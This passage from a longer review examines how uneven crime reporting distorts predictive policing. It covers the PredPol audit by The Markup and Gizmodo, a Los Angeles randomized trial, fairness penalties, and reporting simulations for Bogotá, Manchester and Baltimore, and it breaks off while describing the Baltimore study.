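The assumption that poverty has no direct effect on crime is probably wrong, since the National Academies link racial gaps in victimization largely to poverty and neighborhood conditions. Suppose a poor tract has 150 burglaries and residents report 30% of them, while a rich tract has 100 and residents report 60%. Police then record 45 and 60. A model that assumes equal crime could explain these numbers with 100 burglaries in each tract and reporting rates of 45% and 60%. Its estimate for the poor tract would be closer to the truth than the police count, but still 50 burglaries too low.

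The model can also overestimate crime. Its reporting branch for violent crime includes the share of residents born abroad and the share who cannot speak English, but its crime branch includes neither. For example, if an immigrant tract has 60 assaults, another tract has 100, and residents of both report half, police record 30 and 50. If the two tracts look alike in the phone data, the model may estimate that both had 100 assaults and that immigrants reported only 30% of theirs. That estimate would include 40 assaults that never happened, and police could send extra patrols to the immigrant tract because of it.

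The network's crime branch also uses recent recorded crimes. If police usually record fewer assaults in the immigrant tract, the crime branch can learn this and predict fewer there. But these records contain the same reporting errors that the network is supposed to correct. If the crime branch reproduces those errors, the reporting branch has little left to explain, and the inferred "true" crimes will be close to recorded crimes.

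The inferred rates also can't change from day to day, because the network applies the same census data, five-year estimates published for 2019, to all of 2020. If residents of a tract reported a smaller share of crimes after the murder of George Floyd, their inferred reporting rate would stay the same, and the network would probably estimate that crime had fallen.

Survey data on individual incidents, such as Fogliato and colleagues used, would be a better basis for inferring reporting rates because they at least include unreported crimes. Wu's network is trained only on police files, and only its list of variables comes from the survey literature.

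### What the fairness scores can show

Narrower gaps would be good evidence for the inferred rates only if correct rates always produced narrower gaps. In the four American cities, correct rates could easily widen them. Suppose a poor, mostly Black tract has 30 recorded assaults and a richer, mostly White tract of the same size has 20:

| Reporting rates | Poor, mostly Black tract | Richer, mostly White tract |
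|---|---|---|
| Lower in the poor tract (30% and 50%) | 100 assaults | 40 assaults |
| Higher in the poor tract (60% and 40%) | 50 assaults | 50 assaults |

If poor residents report less, as the choice of variables implies, the true gap is larger than the recorded one. A correct network would then flag the Black tract more often, and its fairness scores would get worse. The scores would improve if the network instead estimated that residents of the Black tract report more.

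In Mexico, recorded crime was lower in poor municipalities, so adding unreported crimes there made the numbers more equal. In the American cities, recorded violence was higher in tracts with more Black residents. Yet the network narrowed every gap between Black and White residents for violent crime, and Wu explains that it reduced the share of minority residents living in flagged tracts. This suggests that the network moved expected violence away from minority tracts, compared with police records. If those tracts are also poorer, correcting for lower reporting in poor tracts should have moved expected violence toward them.

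The network may have inferred higher reporting rates in Black tracts. That would fit the 2023 national survey, in which Black victims reported violent crime more often than White victims, but it would contradict the reason for including poverty. The dissertation does not give the inferred rates by race, so readers can't check.

The new way of flagging tracts could also explain some of the improvement. The ordinary forecasting model was trained to predict whether a tract would have a recorded crime, while the new network flags tracts with above-average inferred crime. Suppose the ordinary model flags tracts that hold 40% of Black residents and 20% of White residents, a relative gap of 100%. If a looser rule flags tracts with 60% and 40%, the gap falls to 50%, even though the rule adds no information about who reports crime. Applying the same flagging rule to both models would separate the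 effect of the rule from the effect of inferring reporting rates.

The fairness scores still have some use because they describe who would live in flagged tracts, which matters to residents whatever the cause. However, three of the four measures rely on the recorded crime that the network is meant to correct. To test the inferred reporting rates, researchers would need an outside measure, such as a local victimization survey in some of the same tracts.

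### Unusual reporting patterns in Mexico City

A newer method avoids assumptions about poor or immigrant neighborhoods by leaving out census data. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, 2026) divides Mexico City into 1,058 small areas and looks for those whose crime records differ from the records of similar areas. It uses about 1.86 million records from the city's prosecutors, with report dates from 2016 to January 2025.

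The method works in four steps:

1. It describes each area by when its crimes occur, what types they are, how long people take to report them and how the numbers change over the years.
2. A neural network condenses this description into a short list of numbers. It learns to do so by telling neighboring areas from distant ones.
3. For each area, the method finds the 32 others with the most similar lists, called peers. Half of these peers are more than about 10 kilometers away, so they are not just the area's neighbors.
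4. It compares the area's original description with the average of its peers. The less they match, the higher the area's divergence score.

For example, an area might resemble its peers in most ways but have a much larger share of its crimes on weekends, which would raise its score. The score does not include the number of crimes. The team flagged the 53 areas with the highest scores, and 45 of them stayed on the list when the team varied the number of peers from 10 to 45.

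The five areas with the highest scores all had fewer recorded crimes than their peers:

| Borough | Recorded crimes | Expected from peers |
|---|---|---|
| Milpa Alta | 33 | 60 |
| Cuajimalpa de Morelos | 45 | 65 |
| Miguel Hidalgo | 36 | 80 |
| Tlalpan | 32 | 52 |
| Milpa Alta (another area) | 43 | 52 |

Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues describe the score as a way to choose areas for further investigation. They do not treat the missing crimes as unreported ones, because land use, policing or real differences in crime could also produce an unusual pattern. Determining whether a flagged area has an unusually low reporting rate would require victimization surveys or other outside data.

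Chance could also explain the high scores of these five areas. The team excluded areas with fewer than 30 records, and these five are just above that limit, while the average area has about 1,760. When 33 crimes are spread over 24 hours, several hours will have none and a few will have three or four, even in an ordinary place. The team argues that the score does not just pick out areas with few crimes, and its correlation with differences in crime counts is only moderate, at 0.36. But having few records can make an area's pattern erratic, which would raise its score.

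The method can also miss widespread underreporting. If residents of 33 similar areas on the edge of the city all report a third of their burglaries, at similar hours and with similar delays, no area will stand out from its peers. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is serious for studying racial disparities because low reporting shared by a whole group would be the hardest kind to detect.

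## PredPol's crime predictions in 38 jurisdictions

In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo examined 5.9 million predictions that the company PredPol had generated for police in 38 American cities and counties. Most of the forecasts discussed so far came from researchers who ran a model themselves.

### Boxes on a map

Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol and released it in 2011. It became the country's most widely used predictive policing software, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a July 2026 overview.

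Subscribing departments set up an automatic feed of their crime reports and chose which crimes to forecast. The software used only the type, place, date and time of each past crime. For each patrol shift, it marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where it predicted those crimes were most likely. PredPol advised officers to "get in the box" during free time and expected their presence to deter crime. Officials in some cities told The Markup that officers often drove to a box and did their paperwork there.

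PredPol argued that software without data on race could not violate civil rights in the way other predictive systems might. But leaving out race doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because in a segregated city the locations of past crimes are closely related to the race of the people who live nearby.

### From an open server to a census map

Gizmodo found the predictions through a page on the Los Angeles Police Department's website, which linked to an unprotected PredPol storage server. The server held more than seven million predictions for dozens of clients, including one forecasting crime in a Venezuelan oil field. The reporters kept American city and county agencies with at least six months of data and dropped predictions made outside the contract dates. That left 5.9 million predictions, from February 2018 to January 2021. PredPol called the data incomplete and erroneous but acknowledged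 that the reports appeared to come from its software.

The reporters then did the following:

1. They matched the location of each prediction to a census block group, which in these places had about 1,600 residents on average.
2. They added census estimates of race and household income for each block group.
3. They ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of predictions.
4. They compared the residents of the top 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction.

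They repeated the calculation with the low and high ends of the census margins of error and published the lowest result. The table's last column shows the median of the 38 rank correlations between each group's population and the number of predictions.

| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 0.16 |
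| Latino residents | 21 | 0.14 |
| Asian residents | 13 | −0.07 |
| White residents | 8 | −0.26 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 | 0.27 |
| Households earning over $200,000 | 8 | −0.21 |

If the boxes were unrelated to race, each group's share would be higher in the most-targeted areas than in the whole jurisdiction in about 19 of the 38 places. The Latino count is close to that, the Black count is moderately higher, and the White count is far lower. In the least-targeted block groups, the White share was higher than in the whole jurisdiction in 28 places, the Latino share in 7 and the Black share in 6. The software therefore avoided White neighborhoods more consistently than it singled out Black or Latino ones.

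The audit's conclusion emphasizes that the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of "Black or Latino residents" in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions (84%). If this counts every jurisdiction where either group's share was higher, it is less striking than it looks. Chance alone would produce about 28 if each group's share were equally likely to be higher or lower, independently of the other's.

On average, the Black share of the most-targeted block groups was 28% higher than the jurisdiction's, and the Latino share was 16% higher. In a city that is 20% Black, for example, a share 28% higher would be about 26%. Some places had much larger gaps, such as Portage, Michigan, where the Black share of the most-targeted block groups was at least seven times the city's.

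A block group is much larger than a prediction box, so these figures could miss differences between neighboring streets. The reporters compared blocks within 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census, the last with data for single blocks. In 89 of them, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block in the group. In one mostly White block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where nearly all residents were Latino. But these 135 were only 2% of the block groups in the study.

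Ten jurisdictions did not follow the overall pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes were on parking lots at shopping centers and other businesses in affluent White neighborhoods. The audit counted the people living nearby as targeted, though the software was probably responding to thefts from shoppers' cars.

### What the audit used for reporting rates

The Markup compared the locations of predictions with the demographics of the residents there, not with the crimes in each department's files. It therefore could not tell whether the predictions were more concentrated in Black and Latino neighborhoods than the crime reports that went into the software. It also had no independent measure of crime for any of the 38 jurisdictions.

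The Markup used national crime-reporting rates from the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Victims reported 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020, and White victims reported violent crime less often than Black or Hispanic victims. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. The Markup concluded that these differences would appear in the predictions. That is plausible, but the audit did not estimate how much of the disparity was caused by differences in reporting.

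The reporters also collected arrest records from 11 departments. In all 11, the most-targeted block groups had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction. Arrest rates in the predicted places were about the same on days with and without a prediction. The software therefore seems to have recommended places that officers already visited often, but the arrest records do not show whether officers went there because of crime or out of habit.

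### The company's reply

MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, said that areas received more boxes because the people living there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". This could mean that they suffered more crime or were more willing to call the police, and the audit's results fit both explanations.

The reply also assumes that residents made the reports, but this was not always true. In Elgin, Illinois, the deputy police chief said the data fed into the algorithm included 911 calls and the incidents behind 121 arrests at Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex. Some of those arrests were of people trespassing after the complex had banned them. The software made about 2,900 predictions there in 29 months, compared with 154 in a mostly White area four miles north. Nobody has shown how many of the 2,900 predictions the software would still have made without the incidents that officers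 found themselves.

MacDonald also defended the company's decision not to even out the predictions between groups, saying that doing so would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". This objection is serious if the boxes mark the places where people suffer the most crime and patrols there prevent some of it, but the audit tested neither condition.

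The evidence on whether PredPol prevents crime is mixed. R Street Institute reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones that tried PredPol in 2013 while it rose in other zones, but the police had not chosen the zones at random. The inspector general of the Los Angeles police found too little data to show that PredPol had reduced crime there. Many departments may not have used the predictions to direct patrols, in which case the predictions neither protected nor burdened residents.

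### Singal's objection

*Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (Singal, 2022) argued that The Markup and Gizmodo had mistaken a disparity for a bias. The journalist Singal reasoned that if Black people are victims of crime more often, an accurate forecast will put more prediction boxes where they live. He compared the racial gap in reporting crime with the gap in victimization. In surveys from 2006 to 2010, Black victims reported 54% of the violent crimes against them and White victims 46%, a rate about 17% higher for Black victims. But Black people were more than twice as likely as White people to suffer a completed violent crime in 2008, and from 2000 to 2019 they were murdered at 5.6 times the White rate.

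Singal is right that the audit does not establish bias, and his argument is strongest for the most dangerous neighborhoods. He cites a part of Chicago where the rate of shootings was nearly 20 times the rate downtown, a difference that a 17% reporting gap cannot explain.

The comparison is weaker for violence in general. In the 2023 national survey, the gap between Black and White people was 33% in reporting rates but 20% in violent victimization. Murder is also a poor guide to the forecasts, which covered burglary, vehicle crime, robbery and assault in places such as Elgin.

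Even a small reporting gap can matter because ranking places turns small differences in recorded crime into large differences in patrols, as in the Oakland example. A Black neighborhood with twice as much violent crime as a White one would get the prediction box even if the records were perfect, but if the two had equal crime, the reporting gap alone would determine which one got it. Neither the audit nor Singal's national figures show how many of the 38 jurisdictions had neighborhoods with similar amounts of crime.

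Singal also objected to the word "targeted", which implies that patrols harm residents. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81% of Black and 83% of Hispanic respondents wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. But people can want officers nearby and still object to how they behave, as Singal acknowledges, so the poll doesn't settle whether more prediction boxes benefit residents.

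Singal criticized the reporters for not checking whether the predictions were accurate. The Markup explained in its methodology that nearly every department had refused to share data on when officers visited the boxes. If an officer visits a box and no crime follows, the prediction may have been wrong, or the officer may have deterred the crime.

### A randomized trial in Los Angeles

The best evidence on what happened when officers did follow such predictions comes from a trial that the Los Angeles police ran between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses the trial to compare arrests by race. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol, which they disclosed in the article.

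Every day, officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had spare time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each cell of the table gives the figure for days with the analyst's map, then the figure for days with the algorithm's.

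| Division | Black share of all arrests | Latino share of all arrests | Arrests inside the boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 12% / 11% | 69% / 69% | 33 / 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 15% / 15% | 57% / 57% | 34 / 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 66% / 67% | 30% / 30% | 102 / 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

The racial makeup of arrests hardly differed, and Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant change. The shares include only Black, Latino and White arrests, and the North Hollywood counts are adjusted because that division had fewer algorithm days.

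Division-wide shares are a weak test, however, because only about 6% of arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely affect them. Across the three divisions, arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, rising from 82 to 182 for Black people, from 67 to 112 for Latino people, and from 20 to 32 for White people. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests in the boxes rose from 70% to 76%, but with so few arrests, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

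Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's success in finding crime. The algorithm's boxes contained about twice as many recorded crimes as the analysts' boxes, and arrests per crime were not significantly higher in any division. But the crime count included offenses of every type, whether the public reported them or officers found them. If officers found more drug offenses inside the algorithm's boxes, both arrests and recorded crimes would rise, and the ratio could stay the same.

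The trial also could not show whether either method was fair. It compared software with analysts and had no days without boxes. It counted arrests but not stops or searches that didn't lead to an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased, and warn that results could be worse if a department forecast crimes over which officers have more discretion.

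The trial gives some support to the claim that patrols protect residents. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programs, presents the 7.4% as an advantage over the analysts, but Brantingham and colleagues write that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

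### A penalty for unequal patrols

Several of the same researchers also tried to make the forecasts more equal. In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues used Indianapolis crime data from 2012 and 2013. They divided the city into cells 300 meters wide and assumed police would patrol the 50 highest-scoring cells each day. They measured a group's patrol level as the average share of its members who lived in those cells.

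An ordinary model chooses its settings so that it fits past crimes as well as possible. The new version instead maximizes:

**fit to past crimes − χ × (sum of the squared differences in patrol level between each pair of groups)**

If the 50 cells contain 2% of White residents, 4% of Black residents and 6% of Hispanic residents, the differences between pairs of groups are 2, 2 and 4 percentage points, and their squares sum to 0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0016 = 0.0024. The sum would be zero if all three percentages were the same. The number χ sets how much accuracy the model gives up to reduce the sum. Unlike PredPol's product, this model uses the race of each area's residents, which it needs to equalize patrols across groups.

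Without the penalty, Hispanic residents would have received 2 to 4 times the patrol level of White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times, depending on the crime. With the penalty, patrol levels were nearly equal for robbery and car theft. For aggravated assault and burglary, they remained 20 to 35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents.

Equalizing patrols made the predictions less accurate. The team divided the share of crimes in the 50 cells by the share of the city's area they covered, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. The model without the penalty scored 30 to 250% higher than the equalized version. The equalized version still scored at least 6, compared with less than 3 for human analysts, but the analysts' scores came from the earlier field trials, not from Indianapolis.

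Mohler and colleagues warn that the penalty can introduce its own bias. If Black and Hispanic neighborhoods have more recorded crime because officers make biased arrests there, the penalty corrects some of that error, and part of the measured loss in accuracy isn't real. But if residents there suffer more crime, the penalty takes patrols away from victims. Determining which is true requires an independent measure of crime, which the audit of the 38 jurisdictions also lacked.

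PredPol did not adopt the method because, according to MacDonald, it would reduce protection. He also said the company had not sent the study to its police clients because it was academic work done independently of PredPol, but two of the researchers served on PredPol's board. The maker of HunchLab, a competing product, took a simpler approach and evened out the number of predictions each neighborhood received.

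### Checking the predictions in Plainfield

Two years after its first audit, The Markup tested the accuracy of PredPol's predictions in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 and the only place that had shared enough data on officers' visits. Plainfield's police said they had never used the software to direct patrols, and they had recorded only 129 visits to 23,760 predicted boxes. The city was a good test because officers could hardly have deterred the crimes that the software predicted.

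The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the other 23,631 predictions with crimes reported between February 25 and December 18, 2018. A prediction counted as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift. The reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
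|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |

Fewer than 100 of the predictions were correct. Unreported crime can't explain this, because even if victims had reported only half of the robberies and assaults, and the software had predicted the unreported ones equally well, its success rate would have been about 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

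However, the success rate makes the software look worse than it was. PredPol issued 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the predicted types. Even if every crime had matched one prediction, only about 1.4% of predictions would have been correct.

In Plainfield, the software anticipated 34 of 336 crimes of the predicted types, or 10%. The Markup described it as slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". A rough calculation gives a more favorable result. The city covers about six square miles, so the robbery and assault boxes took up at most 2% of its area and hours, yet they caught 14% of those crimes. The burglary boxes took up about 3% and caught 7%. The forecasts were better than chance, but these figures rest on 20 and 8 crimes, respectively. The check did not test whether an officer who knew the city's worst corners might have done as well.

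The check did not separate Plainfield's neighborhoods by race, so it doesn't show whether false alarms affected Black or Latino residents more often. Crime in Plainfield may also have been unusually hard to forecast. When Elgin's police complained about the software, the company warned that it might not work well in places with little crime.

### After PredPol

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. That year, 13 of the 38 departments answered the reporters' questions, and 11 of those said they no longer used the software. The Los Angeles police had dropped it in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, had banned predictive policing the same year.

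*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) reports that Geolitica planned to cease operations at the end of 2023, though it had not announced this on its website. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of the crime prediction code, but Momi reports in a law journal that SoundThinking integrated Geolitica's software into its own products. Both accounts may be true, since SoundThinking did plan to use some of Geolitica's other algorithms.

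By July 2026, according to the R Street Institute, standalone predictive policing had largely receded in the United States, and companies were including forecasts in broader packages of police technology. This makes it harder to count the departments that use forecasts. A department may subscribe for patrol management and get predictions as one feature, or choose a plan without them. San Ramon, California, chose the cheapest of Geolitica's three plans, which had no automated predictions.

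Predictive policing has also moved from places to individual people. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page carried a report that Border Patrol units were analyzing Americans' financial records and passing tips to local police, who then pulled over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Audits like the one of PredPol would not detect this, because they compare predicted crime locations with census data and these tips concern individual drivers.

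ResourceRouter still forecasts places. Besides recorded crimes, it uses features of the surroundings, such as vacant lots and laundromats, according to Momi. Whether a lot is vacant does not depend on who calls 911, so differences in crime reporting do not affect this information. But if the software learns from recorded crimes how dangerous a vacant lot is, it will still underestimate the danger of lots in neighborhoods where people rarely call the police.

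## Simulations of uneven reporting in Bogotá and Baltimore

No audit of real forecasts has had a full count of the crimes that took place. When PredPol marked a box in Plainfield and the police recorded nothing there, a burglary may still have gone unreported. In a simulation, researchers generate the crimes by computer, so they know where each one happened. They can hide some, give the rest to forecasting software, and count how many patrols go to the wrong places. However, the results depend on the assumptions behind the simulated city.

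Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated predictive policing in Bogotá to test the common defense that software avoids bias if it is trained on victims' reports instead of arrests. Some American projects have taken this approach. The forecasts in a Pittsburgh field trial, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), used only selected offense reports and 911 calls, and left out arrests, drug offenses, race and income. The Bogotá simulation estimates how much distortion can remain when victims in some neighborhoods call the police less often than victims in others.

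### A city with 19 reporting rates

The test required reporting rates for different parts of one city, which no American survey provides. Akpinar and colleagues therefore used data from Bogotá, Colombia, where the chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 people across all 19 urban districts. In the survey for the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime, depending on the district, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported it to the police.

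The last two columns of this table multiply the survey's rates by each district's population:

| District | Residents | Victims | Reporting rate | Implied crimes | Implied reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 502,000 | 18% | 13% | 90,400 | 11,700 |
| Suba | 1,219,000 | 5% | 19% | 60,900 | 11,600 |
| Puente Aranda | 258,000 | 14% | 32% | 36,200 | 11,600 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 374,000 | 12% | 15% | 44,900 | 6,700 |
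| Kennedy | 1,088,000 | 13% | 28% | 141,500 | 39,600 |

Usaquén, Suba and Puente Aranda would each have about 11,600 reports in police records, even though Usaquén has two and a half times as many victims as Puente Aranda.

### The point process

The simulation uses a self-exciting point process, the kind of model behind PredPol, in which the expected crime rate is a background rate plus a boost from each earlier crime. The version that Lum and Isaac ran in Oakland raised the forecast only in the cell where a crime occurred. This one also raises it nearby, because a burglar often returns to the same area and one shooting can provoke another. The boost fades with time and distance:

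**expected rate = μ + the sum, over earlier crimes, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime) × e^(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)**

As in the Oakland formula, μ is the background rate, θ sets the size of the boost, and ω sets how fast it fades. The added parameter, σ, sets how far the boost spreads, with one value for east–west distances and another for north–south.

If ω is 0.1 per day and σ is 300 meters, a crime committed three days ago and 200 meters away adds 59% as much to the rate as one committed just now on the same spot. A crime committed ten days ago and 600 meters away adds 5% as much.

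Nobody observes which crimes set off which others, so a computer has to estimate this to fit the model. It starts with guesses for the model's settings and uses them to calculate the probability that each crime came from the background or from a particular earlier crime. It then uses those probabilities to improve the settings, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

### Inventing the crimes

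Akpinar and colleagues built their data and forecasts in five steps:

1. The computer scattered a large number of crimes over a map of Bogotá for six simulated years, using a point process with 14 centers of background crime.
2. In each district, it kept a random sample that matched the district's population and its rate of victimization. These became the true crimes. To save computing time, the simulated city had one-fortieth of Bogotá's population.
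3. It marked each true crime as reported or unreported at random, using the district's reporting rate as the probability.
4. It fitted one model to all the true crimes and another to the reported ones, with about four years of data for each.
5. On each of the next 189 days, both models forecast crime in squares one kilometer wide and flagged the 50 squares with the highest forecasts, about 6% of the city.

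They ran the whole procedure 50 times. Because the same kind of model both generated and forecast the crimes, the software had an unrealistically easy task. Any large error in where it sent patrols therefore came from the missing reports.

### Hot spots in the wrong districts

The model given every crime flagged about the right number of squares in each district. The model given only reported crimes shifted hot spots from districts with low reporting rates to districts with high ones. On average, Usaquén received 20% of the hot spots it should have, and Kennedy received 126%, or 3.3 squares too many out of the 50. Antonio Nariño is a small district with a 33% reporting rate. On days when none of its squares were in the true top 50, the model given only reported crimes flagged one there more than three times as often as the model given every crime.

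Akpinar and colleagues also measured how much true crime a square needed before the software would flag it. The figures are expected crimes per square per day in the scaled-down city:

| District | Reporting rate | True crime needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 13% | 0.62 |
| Average of all districts | 23% | 0.45 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 0.27 |

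With complete data, the threshold was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. Uneven reporting changed it because the number of reports is the number of crimes multiplied by the reporting rate. A square in Usaquén with 0.6 crimes a day produces about 0.078 reports, while a square in Kennedy with 0.3 crimes a day produces 0.084, so the software ranks the Kennedy square higher.

The threshold in Rafael Uribe Uribe was 2.7 times the one in Kennedy, a larger gap than reporting rates alone would explain, since its rate was about half of Kennedy's. The rest of the gap probably comes from the study's definition of the threshold as the crime rate of the quietest square flagged in a district that day. The model flagged almost half of Kennedy on an average day, so the flagged squares there were more likely to include a quiet one.

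A much simpler method made the same mistakes. It forecasts crime in each square from a moving average of past counts, giving recent days more weight. In Pittsburgh, a moving average had captured more crime on average than more complex models, including point processes. Replacing PredPol's formula with another is therefore unlikely to solve the problem if both learn from the same reports.

The simulation does not show which social groups would gain or lose patrols. The survey data did not include race, and the errors did not consistently match districts' class. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, though it also contains poor neighborhoods. The districts with too many hot spots ranged from working class to middle class.

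The reporting rates for single districts are also uncertain. If the survey divided its respondents evenly, each district had only about 66 victims, which gives a typical reporting rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Even if people reported equally often everywhere, chance would give the district rates a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the published rates have a standard deviation of 6. The real districts may therefore differ much less in reporting than the simulated ones. The simulation still shows how the software would behave in a city with such differences, but its results may not be an accurate map of patrols in Bogotá.

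### Correcting the forecasts with survey rates

A department that knew the reporting rate in each district could correct its forecasts by dividing each one by the rate for its district. Akpinar and colleagues tested this under ideal conditions, using the exact rates that had generated the simulated data. In the districts they compared, the corrected number of hot spots was at least as close to the right number as the uncorrected one.

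But the corrected forecasts often flagged the wrong squares within a district. In Usaquén, they flagged squares with visibly less true crime than those flagged by forecasts based on complete data. In Engativá, the correction moved the threshold further from the right level.

The main reason is chance. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have 15 crimes in a month. At a reporting rate of 13%, police should hear of about two in each, but they might hear of one in the first and four in the second. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 8 and 31. The correction is right on average, but it magnifies random variation most where reporting rates are lowest. Software that flags only the highest estimates will therefore tend to flag squares where an unusually large share of crimes happened to be reported.

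The simulation by Akpinar and colleagues does not quite support their conclusion that a full correction would need a reporting rate for each square, and therefore separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. They gave every square in a district the same reporting rate, so a perfect survey of each square would have produced the same rates they already had. The correction failed because each square had too few reports. In a real city, reporting rates also vary within districts, so a correction by district would probably do worse than it did in the simulation.

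In *Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events*, Riascos Villegas, Ñungo and colleagues propose a way to estimate each square's underreporting rate without a survey. Police can visit only some squares each day. The method treats the crimes they observe there as the true number and uses citizens' complaints for the other squares. Comparing the two over many days gives an estimate of how many crimes each square's complaints miss. The next day's visits favor squares with high expected crime and squares with little data. Visiting squares with little data also counteracts the feedback loop, because patrols don't return only to places with many recorded crimes.

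The method's weak point is its assumption that visiting officers see all the crime in a square. A patrol might notice a street robbery, but it will seldom notice a man hitting his wife at home, or a burglary that the residents have not discovered. The team tested the method on simulated crimes and on more than 35,000 real incidents a year from Bogotá, using official reports and telephone complaints together as a proxy for actual crime. Both sources depend on someone telling the authorities, so the proxy also missed crimes that nobody reported.

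### Map scale

The random variation that spoiled the correction has a larger effect in smaller areas. *The accuracy of crime statistics* (Buil-Gil, 2021) measured this effect with a simulation of Manchester, England. The simulation used census data to create an artificial population, and the national victimization survey to assign each person a number of crimes and each crime a chance of reaching the police. It then compared the crimes known to the police with all crimes, on maps with four sizes of area.

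About 62% of crimes were unknown to the police at every scale, but the share varied much more between small areas than between large ones. The last column is a calculation of how much the share would vary by chance alone, if every crime had the same probability of reaching the police:

| Number of areas | Average crimes per area | Unknown to police, lowest to highest | Standard deviation (points) | Expected from chance (points) |
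|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,530 | 296 | 49–74% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 282 | 1,605 | 57–66% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 56 | 8,082 | 61–65% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 14,144 | 61–64% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last column comes from a standard formula, in which *p* is the share unknown to the police and *n* is the number of crimes in an area:

**standard deviation from chance = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)**

Chance therefore explains most of the variation, even in the smallest areas, where real differences in how often residents report account for less than 2 points. Errors are larger in maps of small areas, which the study presents as evidence of more bias, but most of these errors come from small numbers and would not repeatedly hurt the same places.

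Random errors shrink as data accumulate, so ten times as many crimes would cut them by about two-thirds, but a lasting difference in reporting rates between racial groups would not shrink. The Manchester simulation could hardly produce such a difference, because being White had no statistically significant effect on reporting in the survey for any of its four crime types. The simulation also included only a few personal traits and an index of local poverty, so it left out other causes, such as a bad reputation of the local police.

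Forecasting software uses much smaller areas than these maps. About 43 of PredPol's boxes would fit in one of the squares in the Bogotá simulation. If an area has 10 crimes and the true reporting rate is 38%, the share reported to police will typically differ from that rate by about 15 percentage points through chance alone. Software that gives the most weight to recent crimes has even fewer reports to average. A department could avoid much of this noise by forecasting for larger areas, but a whole ward is too large for an officer to patrol in a spare hour.

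### Three ways to patrol Baltimore

Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, asked whether predictive policing treats Black and White neighborhoods less equally than ordinary hot spot policing, which sends officers to places with much recent crime. The team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, took more than 200,000 records from Baltimore's open data site and treated them as all the crimes that happened. They then replayed 300 days, starting on January 1, 2019, and compared three ways of assigning officers to neighborhoods:

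- PredPol's published formula, applied to whole neighborhoods instead of small boxes.
- A hot spot map of the past month's crimes. The mapping method, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth hill at the site of each crime and adds up the hills.
- The same kind of map, made from the past year's crimes.

Each simulated day, officers discovered some crimes and victims reported others. Both kinds entered the data that guided the next day's patrols. The team ran eight scenarios 20 times each, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the reporting rate (0% or 40%).

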